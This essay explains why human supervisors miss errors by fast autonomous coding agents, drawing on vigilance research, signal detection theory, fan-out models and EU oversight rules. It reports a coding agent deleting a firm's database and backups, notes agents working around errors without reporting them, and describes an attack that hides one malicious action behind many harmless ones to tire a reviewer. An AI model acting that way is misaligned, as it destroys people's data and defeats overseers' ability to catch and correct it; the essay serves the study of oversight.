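# Why expert supervisors still fail to catch fast-acting autonomous agents

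## What it means to supervise an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and stopping its errors. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a failing set of tests. Before each command, the agent shows an approval prompt and waits for the developer to allow or refuse it. The developer gets three hundred of these prompts in an afternoon. Nearly all the commands list a folder, open a file or run the tests again. One deletes a folder that the agent has mistaken for leftover test data, but which holds the only copy of a customer's records. The developer knows what a delete command does and would refuse this one if it came alone, but it comes between two harmless requests that look much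 like it, and the developer allows it.

Psychologists and engineers studied such lapses decades before coding agents existed, mostly in aircraft, power stations and factories. They wanted to know why competent people with the authority and every reason to intervene let through errors they would recognise at once in other circumstances.

### Where a person can act

A supervisor can act at four points, and they differ in how much time and information they offer.

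Before the work starts, a person can limit which folders the agent can change, which commands it can run, and which passwords it holds. These limits work without anyone watching, but someone has to foresee the danger. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length technical review, illustrates this with a database incident in which the same access covered both the live data and the data needed for recovery. Warning an agent against an action in its instructions does not remove its ability to take that action. Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, so that a good record at editing files would not count towards permission to alter a database.

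The next form of supervision is approval of each action. The agent waits for an answer, so the developer could spend ten minutes on the delete command, but is under pressure to decide faster because the other 299 requests also need review and work stands idle in the meantime. A refusal must also stop the action. Jarmak distinguishes a gate that blocks the action from an advisory review, where the action can go ahead even after a reviewer records a rejection.

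A person can also watch the agent's run as it happens, without a pause to think. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what there is to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools and the inputs it gives them, its changing plans, its exchanges with other programs, and its outputs. All this appears faster than anyone can properly review it. The person watching is usually also the user, who has their own work to finish.

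The remaining option is to review the agent's work afterwards. Jarmak describes a typical review, in which the tests pass and a reviewer examines a compact summary of the changed lines. The record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. An error that passes the checks provided and raises no warning is a silent defect. Later review is often the only chance of finding one, but it comes too late to protect the customer's records.

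### The steps of a catch

To catch an error, a supervisor has to look at the right thing, notice that something is wrong, understand what will follow, decide to object, and stop the action before the harm is done. The developer could have failed at any of these steps. Perhaps they clicked without reading the command, or read it without noticing the folder's name. They may have seen the name but not known that the folder held customer records. Or they may have had a doubt but assumed the agent had a good reason and let it continue. In a run without prompts, they might have judged everything correctly but pressed the stop button a second after the folder was gone.

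A supervisor who succeeds at only four of the five steps still fails to prevent the harm. The word "expert" is therefore too coarse, and three kinds of expertise need separate treatment. The first is subject knowledge, such as a database administrator's knowledge of databases. It helps most with understanding. It also helps a good deal with noticing, because an expert knows what normal looks like, but it does not make the supervisor look.

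Experience with the particular agent is a separate kind of expertise. A developer who has used an agent for months may have learned that it confuses test data with real data, and will read its delete commands with that in mind. But the developer may also have learned that the agent is nearly always right, which is a reason to read less. Finally, skill at monitoring is the ability to sustain attention across a stream of mostly uneventful information. Some jobs train people to do this, but writing software is not obviously one of them.

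In practice, a supervisor can have one of these kinds of expertise without another. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents trusted that an agent would do what its plan said and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People also relied too much on agents just outside their own specialty, such as when an experienced programmer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Such a programmer knows a lot about software but fairly little about the code the agent is writing, and may not notice that gap.

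### Names for the ways supervision fails

The developer's situation is called supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, while the system does the task. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined supervisory control in remotely operated underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator might record the arm movements that take a nut off a bolt, start the routine with one button, and pull on a control stick to take over again. This arrangement made sense because the person was still better at judgement and the computer could handle the repetition.

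Research since then has named several ways supervision fails. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, even when they are trying hard.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants, and so missing failures. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. On this account, complacency has more to do with how people divide their attention than with laziness. A developer who answers email while an agent works faces the same competition for attention.

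Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the automation gave no warning (an error of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome the complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Their review covers automated systems and decision aids from before 2010, so it does not establish what happens with agents that act on their own.

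Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability in a given situation. Too much trust leads to complacency, and too little leads people to ignore the system or switch it off. According to slides from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, trust, which is an attitude, often correlates only weakly with dependence, which is a behaviour. A survey in which developers say they distrust their agents is therefore poor evidence that the developers check them.

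Confirmation fatigue is the decline in scrutiny of each request as a person answers many similar ones. Mitchell and colleagues use the term approval fatigue for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unlike the vigilance decrement, confirmation fatigue affects people who are busy throughout, like the developer in the example who answered three hundred prompts.

### Bainbridge's argument

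*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that better automation makes the human operator's job harder. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are essentially watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

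Taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill decays with disuse, so a former manual operator who has since only monitored the plant may have become a novice again. Knowledge also fades with disuse. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

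Even an operator whose skills are intact lacks the current understanding of the system's state needed to take over from it, a condition the later literature calls being out of the loop. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone monitoring an automated system who has to act at once has no time for this and decides on minimal information. Takeover also demands more skill than usual, because the operator is called on when something is already wrong.

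Bainbridge thought operators could not even watch well. The paper cites vigilance research from 1950 to argue that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms can do this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

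Fast agents pose a harder problem. Companies install a computer to make decisions because it decides more quickly than a person and takes more into account, so a person cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct. The person can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how far it can be trusted to assess them. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If a person must follow the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even where that is technically second best. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. Where none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she recommends not building the plant.

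Bainbridge drew these conclusions from earlier studies and knowledge of real plants, not from a new experiment, and did not estimate how often operators miss a failure. Plants also differ from coding agents. Many plants have a documented correct course against which a trained monitor can compare the process. A coding agent picks its own route to the goal, so its supervisor often has no such standard and, if anything, has a harder job. Bainbridge also observed that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. This applies directly to coding agents, which can leave a supervisor unaware of a problem by working around an error message without reporting it.

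Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument directly to agents. In a position paper, they argue that long use of AI systems erodes the critical thinking and subject skills that oversight needs, though they describe the evidence for this as still emerging. This lasting loss of skill is the less certain half of the case, since a developer can fall out of the loop within a day without losing any skill.

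### What the rules assume

The question has become pressing because agents now complete long tasks without anyone approving the intermediate steps, and because lawmakers have made the human overseer a main safeguard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at work in customer service, recruitment, clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure. Human oversight is not an effective safeguard if people cannot do what the rules expect of them.

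The most prominent of these rules is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The system must enable its overseers, as appropriate, to do five things:

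- understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

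For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The list follows the steps of catching an agent's error quite closely, from monitoring through interpretation to the stop button. It covers the abilities overseers need, but the article sets no required success rate or time limit. The article requires only that people can stay aware of automation bias, and according to Parasuraman and Manzey, instructions do not prevent that bias.

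Article 14 does not apply yet. The original date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

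Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. The Act does not define "agent", as Nannini and colleagues point out, and whether the article applies depends on how the agent is used. They classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk but not a coding agent as such, so Article 14 would probably not help the developer with the three hundred prompts.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines whether rules requiring human oversight can work, based on a survey of 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these expectations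 with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight the policies call for. Advice from an algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate, but when they depart from it they are typically wrong to do so. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift blame for an algorithm's failures to the official who signed off on its decisions.

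In most of Green's cases, an official such as a judge or child-welfare worker receives a risk score and then makes the decision. The official has one output to consider, and nothing happens until they act. An agent's supervisor faces a long run of actions, some of which take effect immediately, so the finding probably understates the difficulty of supervising agents, which the survey did not examine. Green proposed reversing the burden of proof rather than removing the human and letting the algorithm decide. An agency would have to publish evidence that its planned oversight works, and win approval after public review, before it could use the algorithm.

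## What time and probability alone allow a supervisor to catch

Green wanted agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. They can work out part of the answer with arithmetic, without an experiment. Even a supervisor who knows the subject, never tires or daydreams, and examines every item properly needs time to act, can examine only one thing at a time, and usually has to judge from inconclusive evidence. Each of these constraints limits what the supervisor can catch.

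### The deadline

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to finish before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the effect is irreversible

The supervisor's response time and the agent's time to cause harm are both measured from the first visible sign of trouble. Suppose a developer takes four seconds to notice a delete command, five to work out what it will destroy, three to decide to object and two to press the stop button. Each step is quick, but together they take fourteen seconds. If the folder is gone in nine, the developer will have been too late to save it despite making no mistakes.

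In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The founder attributes the loss to a single request to the company's cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Someone watching would have had at most nine seconds to intervene, and possibly none, because a single request may be impossible to stop partway.

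People do not always take the same time over a task, so the deadline is really a matter of probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats it that way when it estimates how often reactor operators will fail at a task. The method in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022) divides a task into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, plus coordination where several teams take part. It then gives the overall chance of failure as

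P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the chance that the operators make a mistake even when they have enough time. Pt is the chance that they need more time than is available. Operators who never make mistakes have a Pc of zero but still fail with probability Pt.

Expertise can lower Pt by making people faster. In one of the NRC's examples, a crew needs 30 minutes to bring a portable generator into use, but a highly experienced crew might need 25. If 40 minutes are available, and completion times vary as much as the NRC suggests for control-room crews, the ordinary crew would miss the deadline about 15% of the time and the experienced crew about 5%. If the crews instead typically needed 30 and 25 seconds, and had only nine seconds, both would miss the deadline more than 99.9% of the time. Experience therefore helps considerably when people need roughly as long as they have, but hardly at all when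 the agent is several times faster than they are. The exact percentages depend on how much completion times vary, and the NRC warns that these times may vary more outside a control room.

These figures also apply only if the supervisor is looking in the right place. A supervisor with several agents to watch has to look at them in turn. If they glance at each one once a minute, a nine-second event will fall between two glances 85% of the time.

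### Review load

An approval prompt removes the deadline because the agent waits for an answer, but the supervisor still has to keep up with the requests. Review load is the share of a supervisor's time that properly examining every incoming item would take. It equals the rate at which items arrive multiplied by the time each review takes.

Suppose a request takes 15 seconds to examine and each agent sends one every 40 seconds. Two agents send 180 requests an hour, which take 45 minutes to examine, so the load is 0.75. Three agents send 270, which would take 67.5 minutes, so the load is 1.125. The supervisor can examine only 240 an hour, so the backlog grows by 30 requests every hour. After an eight-hour day it reaches 240 requests, or another hour of work.

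A backlog builds up only if the agents keep working while their requests are in the queue. If each agent waits for an answer before starting its next 40 seconds of work, the supervisor can examine everything, but each agent is idle for at least 15 of every 55 seconds, and longer whenever two requests coincide. The agents' owner pays for that idle time and may be tempted to drop the approval step.

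Even a load below one causes delays, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes the supervisor exactly 15 seconds, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 22.5 seconds at a load of 0.75 and 67.5 seconds at a load of 0.9. These delays matter most where an action goes ahead unless somebody objects, because the wait reduces the time left to object. Even a supervisor who is free a quarter of the time will then reach many requests too late.

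An expert may need less time for each request. At 10 seconds instead of 15, three agents produce a load of 0.75 and a fourth brings it to exactly one, so taking a third less time lets the expert supervise roughly one more agent. A supervisor can also appear to keep up by examining each request less thoroughly. Someone who clears every request from ten of these agents has only four seconds for each.

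*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole institutions, such as patent offices and academic journals. Reviewers can do their job properly only while the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the time they have. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This suggests that reviewers under time pressure lower their standards, which is harder to see from outside than a backlog of unread work.

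If the load keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays overload. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. The paper concerns places where anyone can submit work, and Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. A company that runs its own agents has more control over the load because it can decide how many to run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

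### How many machines one person can run

Robotics researchers faced this problem before coding agents existed. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort, which is roughly the time a person needs to get the robot going again.

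fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

With the figures from the coding example, fan-out is (15 + 40) / 15, or about 3.7. At any moment, the supervisor is reviewing one agent while the other 2.7 are working.

This is an upper limit, because interaction effort grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divided that effort into choosing which robot to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. With more robots, the choice is harder and the supervisor switches more often between unrelated situations. They thought regaining context was probably the main limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do. If regaining context adds five seconds to each of the coding agent's requests, fan-out falls from 3.7 to 3.

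A year later, Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured how many were moving on average. Participants competed for cash prizes because earlier volunteers had not tried very hard. People kept an average of 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles.

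In another race, Olsen and Wood made the simple robots three times as fast without changing their abilities or controls. Average fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner, so it needs help sooner. The experiment supports the general relationship better than the exact equation. The researchers could not measure interaction time directly and had to calculate it from the other two quantities, and the results fitted less well when fan-out was very low.

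In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time a machine spends waiting for its operator. The operator may be busy with another machine or may not have realised that this one needs help.

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the coding example, an average wait of 25 seconds lowers fan-out from 3.7 to 2. When Cummings and Mitchell put waiting times from a drone simulation into the equation, the predicted fan-out fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators were slow to realise that a drone needed attention.

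Fan-out probably overstates how well a person can supervise coding agents, because it measures how many machines the person can keep productive, not how many errors the person catches. A maze robot visibly stops when it hits a wall, but a coding agent that has misunderstood its task often continues at full speed and looks just as productive.

### Why rare dangers get through

Suppose now that the supervisor has all the time they need and reads every request. The evidence is still often ambiguous. A command to delete a folder of test data looks somewhat riskier than a command to list files, but most such deletions are harmless. The supervisor has to decide how suspicious a request must look before they object.

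*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) reviews research on vigilance and summarises signal detection theory, which separates two things that affect whether a supervisor objects to a request. If every request were scored by how dangerous it looks, safe requests would cluster around a low score and dangerous ones around a higher score, but the two groups would overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. It reflects how well the supervisor can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. The response criterion is the score at which the supervisor starts to object, and it reflects how cautious they are. A supervisor who becomes more cautious will catch more dangerous requests but also refuse more safe ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

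The best criterion follows from comparing costs. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often evidence like this comes from a dangerous request than from a safe one. Allowing the request risks a miss, and the expected cost is proportional to p × likelihood ratio × cost of a miss. Refusing it risks a false objection, and the expected cost is proportional to (1 − p) × cost of a false objection. The supervisor should therefore object when

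likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false objection / cost of a miss)

Gawron gives a slightly longer version, which also includes the benefits of correct decisions.

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false objection. The right-hand side is then 999 / 100, or about 10, so the supervisor should object only to evidence that is at least ten times as common among dangerous requests as among safe ones. This means objecting whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. Even with this low threshold, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 catches about 44% of the dangerous requests, and one with a d′ of 3 catches about 77%. These figures assume that the scores in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread.

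A supervisor with a d′ of 2 has reasonably good judgement. If half the requests were dangerous and both kinds of error were equally bad, they would be right 84% of the time, and a supervisor with a d′ of 3 would be right 93% of the time. Supervisors miss so many dangerous requests here because such requests are rare, and a suspicious-looking request is usually harmless.

The consequences of errors also matter a great deal. The table shows the result of following the best rule when one request in a thousand is dangerous.

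| Cost of a miss relative to a false objection | Dangerous requests caught, d′ = 2 | Safe requests refused, d′ = 2 | Dangerous requests caught, d′ = 3 | Safe requests refused, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 21% | under 0.01% |
| 100 times | 44% | 1.6% | 77% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 times | 98% | 56% | 99% | 23% |

If missing a dangerous request is as bad as refusing a safe one, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 should let almost everything through, and catches under 1% of the dangerous requests. The bottom row may be more realistic when a company's only copy of its customer records is at stake. A supervisor that cautious can catch nearly every dangerous request, but one with a d′ of 2 has to refuse more than half of the safe ones. Few people would keep using an agent whose safe requests were refused that often. Each refusal also takes time to sort out, which adds to the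 review load.

If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the developer who answers three hundred prompts in an afternoon sees a dangerous one about every three afternoons. With a d′ of 2 and the 100-to-1 costs, the developer refuses about five harmless requests each afternoon and still lets a dangerous one through about every sixth afternoon. With a d′ of 3, one gets through about every fourteenth afternoon. Subject knowledge raises d′, and going from 2 to 3 cuts the misses by more than half. In the remaining misses, the developer read the request, weighed it correctly and made the best decision the evidence allowed, so they are not lapses of attention.

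Expertise can also raise d′ only as far as the information on the screen allows. If nothing in a request distinguishes the folder with the customer records from an ordinary test folder, d′ is zero for both a beginner and the best database administrator. The administrator may know to check the folder's contents, but checking takes longer than 15 seconds.

The rule requires the supervisor to know how common dangerous requests are, and most people can only guess from experience. Suppose the true rate is one in a thousand, but a long quiet spell leads the supervisor to believe it is one in ten thousand. With a d′ of 2 and the same penalties for errors, the share of dangerous requests they catch drops from 44% to about 10%. Gawron describes a hypothesis that a person who rarely objects concludes that danger is rare, becomes still less willing to object, and so finds even less of it.

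The percentages are not forecasts for real supervisors. Gawron reports several objections that the psychologist Donald Broadbent raised in 1971: the scores may not follow normal curves with equal spread, people may not be able to reduce varied evidence to a single score, and they do not always decide rationally. The exact shape of the curves matters especially for rare events, because the best criterion lies far out in the tail of the safe requests. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained people miss rare targets. The general relationship is more secure than the numbers, because it needs only some overlap between dangerous and safe requests.

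### A reviewer who tires

So far the supervisor has given the last request of the day as much care as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled, and r(ℓ) is the chance that they catch a dangerous one. C is the number they can handle before they start to tire, the slope is how much that chance drops with each further request, and r_min is its minimum.

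Turan set reliability to fall by 0.02 with each request after the first C, to a minimum of 0.2. With a C of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25. Reliability then falls to 0.9 after 30 requests and 0.5 after 50. After 65 it stays at 0.2, which means the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous requests.

Turan combined this reviewer with an automatic guard, a program that used fixed rules and a language model to give each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to the reviewer. The test set had 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, which keeps the guard from approving some dangerous ones but also tires the reviewer sooner.

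With a C of 25, the best result came from sending 64% of actions to the reviewer, which let 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. For a reviewer with more stamina, at a C of 50, 22% got through at the best setting and 39% under full review. An extra request is worth sending only if the chance of catching something in it outweighs the attention it takes from later requests.

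Turan assumed the model's fatigue formula and its values rather than fitting them to real reviewers, and acknowledges that the advantage of partial review follows directly from these assumptions. Reliability in the model depends only on the number of requests, so the reviewer never recovers during a break. If real people tire much more slowly, or the guard is very bad at spotting danger, reviewing everything could still be the best choice. Controlled experiments are needed to find out how people's scrutiny changes over many prompts.

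The risk labels are also weak evidence. Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. To measure agreement, Turan had three language-model personas, not people, label the same actions. The personas were instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately, with the pragmatic one labelling 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. About two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous by Turan's labels, so the percentages do not carry over to an ordinary working day. The model of the reviewer is too generous in one respect, because a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. The expert with a d′ of 3 in the earlier example misses 23% of dangerous requests even before tiring.

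Turan also used the model to simulate an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. Beyond that point the reviewer began to tire in this case too, and the attack succeeded roughly 80% of the time after about 250 harmless actions.

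## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation

Turan had to guess how quickly a reviewer's attention fails. Psychologists began measuring a closely related decline during the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, they watched a screen for small blips. *Vigilance and Target Detection* (Warm, 1993), a review chapter from the US National Academies, describes them as extensively trained and obviously motivated. They still missed more blips the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

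### How detection falls during a watch

Mackworth's clock test, which he reported in 1948, isolated the task of watching. A pointer moved around a blank white dial in equal steps, one each second. About every two minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that some people did this for two hours without a break, while others did two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour rest.

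The share of skips that people detected fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who rested after the first half-hour recovered completely. Many later experiments with other tasks found the same pattern. According to Warm, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can start within the first few minutes.

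People also miss many signals before their performance starts to decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching is based on Mackworth's work, but the results suggest that detection declines steadily rather than collapsing.

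Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Some participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Mackworth warned others to expect more skips whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* attributes the benefit of the call to the interruption, since urging people to be especially attentive did not help. Telling people how well they were doing also reduced the decline. An agent's supervisor rarely gets such feedback, because nobody reports a silent defect when the supervisor misses it.

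### Losing sensitivity or becoming more cautious about objecting

In signal detection theory, a supervisor could miss more errors over time because their sensitivity has fallen or because they now demand more evidence before objecting. In the second case, the supervisor still notices that a delete command looks odd, so a reminder of the harm a mistake could do might be enough to make them object. The reminder would do little for a supervisor who can no longer tell the odd command from ordinary ones.

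Early experiments gave conflicting results about which change was responsible. In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman showed that much of the conflict came from differences between the tasks. In some tasks, the observer can see everything needed for the judgement at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In others, the observer has to compare the display with a remembered standard, as when both lights are slightly dimmer than usual. Parasuraman found that sensitivity had fallen in earlier studies only when people had to judge events in quick succession against a remembered standard.

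Parasuraman then tested this with sounds. Some listeners heard bursts of noise and had to pick out those that contained a tone. Others heard a series of tones and had to pick out the slightly louder ones, which meant remembering the normal loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. In every condition, listeners reported fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms over time, as they would if they were becoming more reluctant to respond. Their sensitivity fell only when they had to remember the normal loudness and the sounds came 30 times a minute.

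A developer watching an agent's commands scroll past is probably in a similar position. The commands come quickly, and the developer compares each one with a memory of what the agent normally does. But telling a suspicious command from a safe one takes more thought than judging loudness, so the analogy is only suggestive.

See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority, including many where Parasuraman's scheme predicted no loss. Thomson and colleagues (2016) replied that some of these losses could be a statistical artefact. In an easy task, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If they become more reluctant to respond, their detections fall but their false alarms barely can, so the usual calculation gives a lower value for sensitivity.

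Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group's list included other creatures as decoys, which produced more false alarms. Comparing responses to the targets and decoys showed that people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two apart. Critics objected that the researchers had overlooked large parts of the earlier literature.

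McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a different method, which measures how detection changes with signal strength. They found lower sensitivity, greater reluctance to report a signal, and more lapses, in which people fail to respond. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a large existing dataset and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

The growing reluctance to respond is therefore much better established than the loss of sensitivity. Craig (1978) examined 30 published studies and argued that participants start out expecting too many signals, then respond less often as they learn the true rate. Some of this reluctance may be sensible, since the cost rule in the previous section recommends the same adjustment when dangerous requests are rare. During a lapse, however, a developer does not take in the command at all, so knowing about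 databases does not help.

### Exhaustion or boredom

Researchers also disagree about why performance declines. Some think sustained watching depletes the limited mental resources people use to hold information in mind and compare it with what they see, faster than people can restore them. Others attribute the decline to work that demands too little. Robertson and colleagues (1997) proposed that repetition makes people "mindless", so that they respond out of routine while their attention is elsewhere. Supervisors need less to process or more rest if exhaustion is the cause, but lightening their work could make performance worse if they are bored.

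Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the two accounts in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They had 64 students inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes. Twenty pictures appeared each minute, and one in twenty showed a damaged part. Half the students pressed a key when they saw a damaged part. The rest pressed it for every good part and did nothing when they saw a damaged one, a task Robertson's group had designed to encourage mindless responding.

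Detection fell less among the students who pressed the key for nearly every picture than in the other group. If mindlessness caused the decline, their detection should have fallen more, and they should have found the work less taxing. But both groups rated the workload about equally high, and much higher than other students rated a simple card-sorting task. Both also reported more distress than the card sorters, and worried more about their performance after the session than before it.

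These results are evidence against the idea that people stop making an effort, but they are weaker evidence that a mental resource runs out, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull can also feel like hard work. Both groups also reported less engagement than the card sorters, as one would expect if their attention had drifted. Only 16 students in each group completed each questionnaire, and Warm was a leading proponent of the resource account. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover all the findings and that several causes often operate together.

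Warm describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), who trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect certain targets automatically. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the session, while performance on tasks that still required deliberate attention declined as usual. This kind of training is less likely to help a coding agent's supervisor, because an agent's harmful actions do not share a fixed appearance that the supervisor could learn to spot automatically.

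### Watching an aid that usually works

Mackworth's participants had no automation to help them. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested whether such help makes people less watchful.

Forty students monitored a simulated radar screen that showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths. For two hours, they had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these cases. The researchers warned these students that the aid would occasionally miss a case and that they were its backup. The aid missed two of the 24 cases, one during the first half-hour and one near the end. The table compares how the two groups dealt with these two cases.

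| | Average time to notice the early case | Students who noticed it | Average time to notice the late case | Students who noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 28.2 seconds | 20 of 20 | 26.0 seconds | 15 of 20 |
| Without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 20 of 20 | 23.9 seconds | 16 of 20 |

The two groups missed almost the same number of cases, although Thackray and Touchstone had expected the students with the aid to miss more, especially late in the session. The students with the aid took twice as long to notice its first failure, but by the second failure the difference in time was not statistically significant. The researchers suggested that these students took their role as backup seriously and kept up their effort. The two groups rated their effort and attentiveness similarly, which fits that explanation.

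The early delay of 14 seconds had no consequences in this experiment because each case stayed on the screen for 90 seconds. The whole PocketOS deletion, by contrast, took less than 14 seconds.

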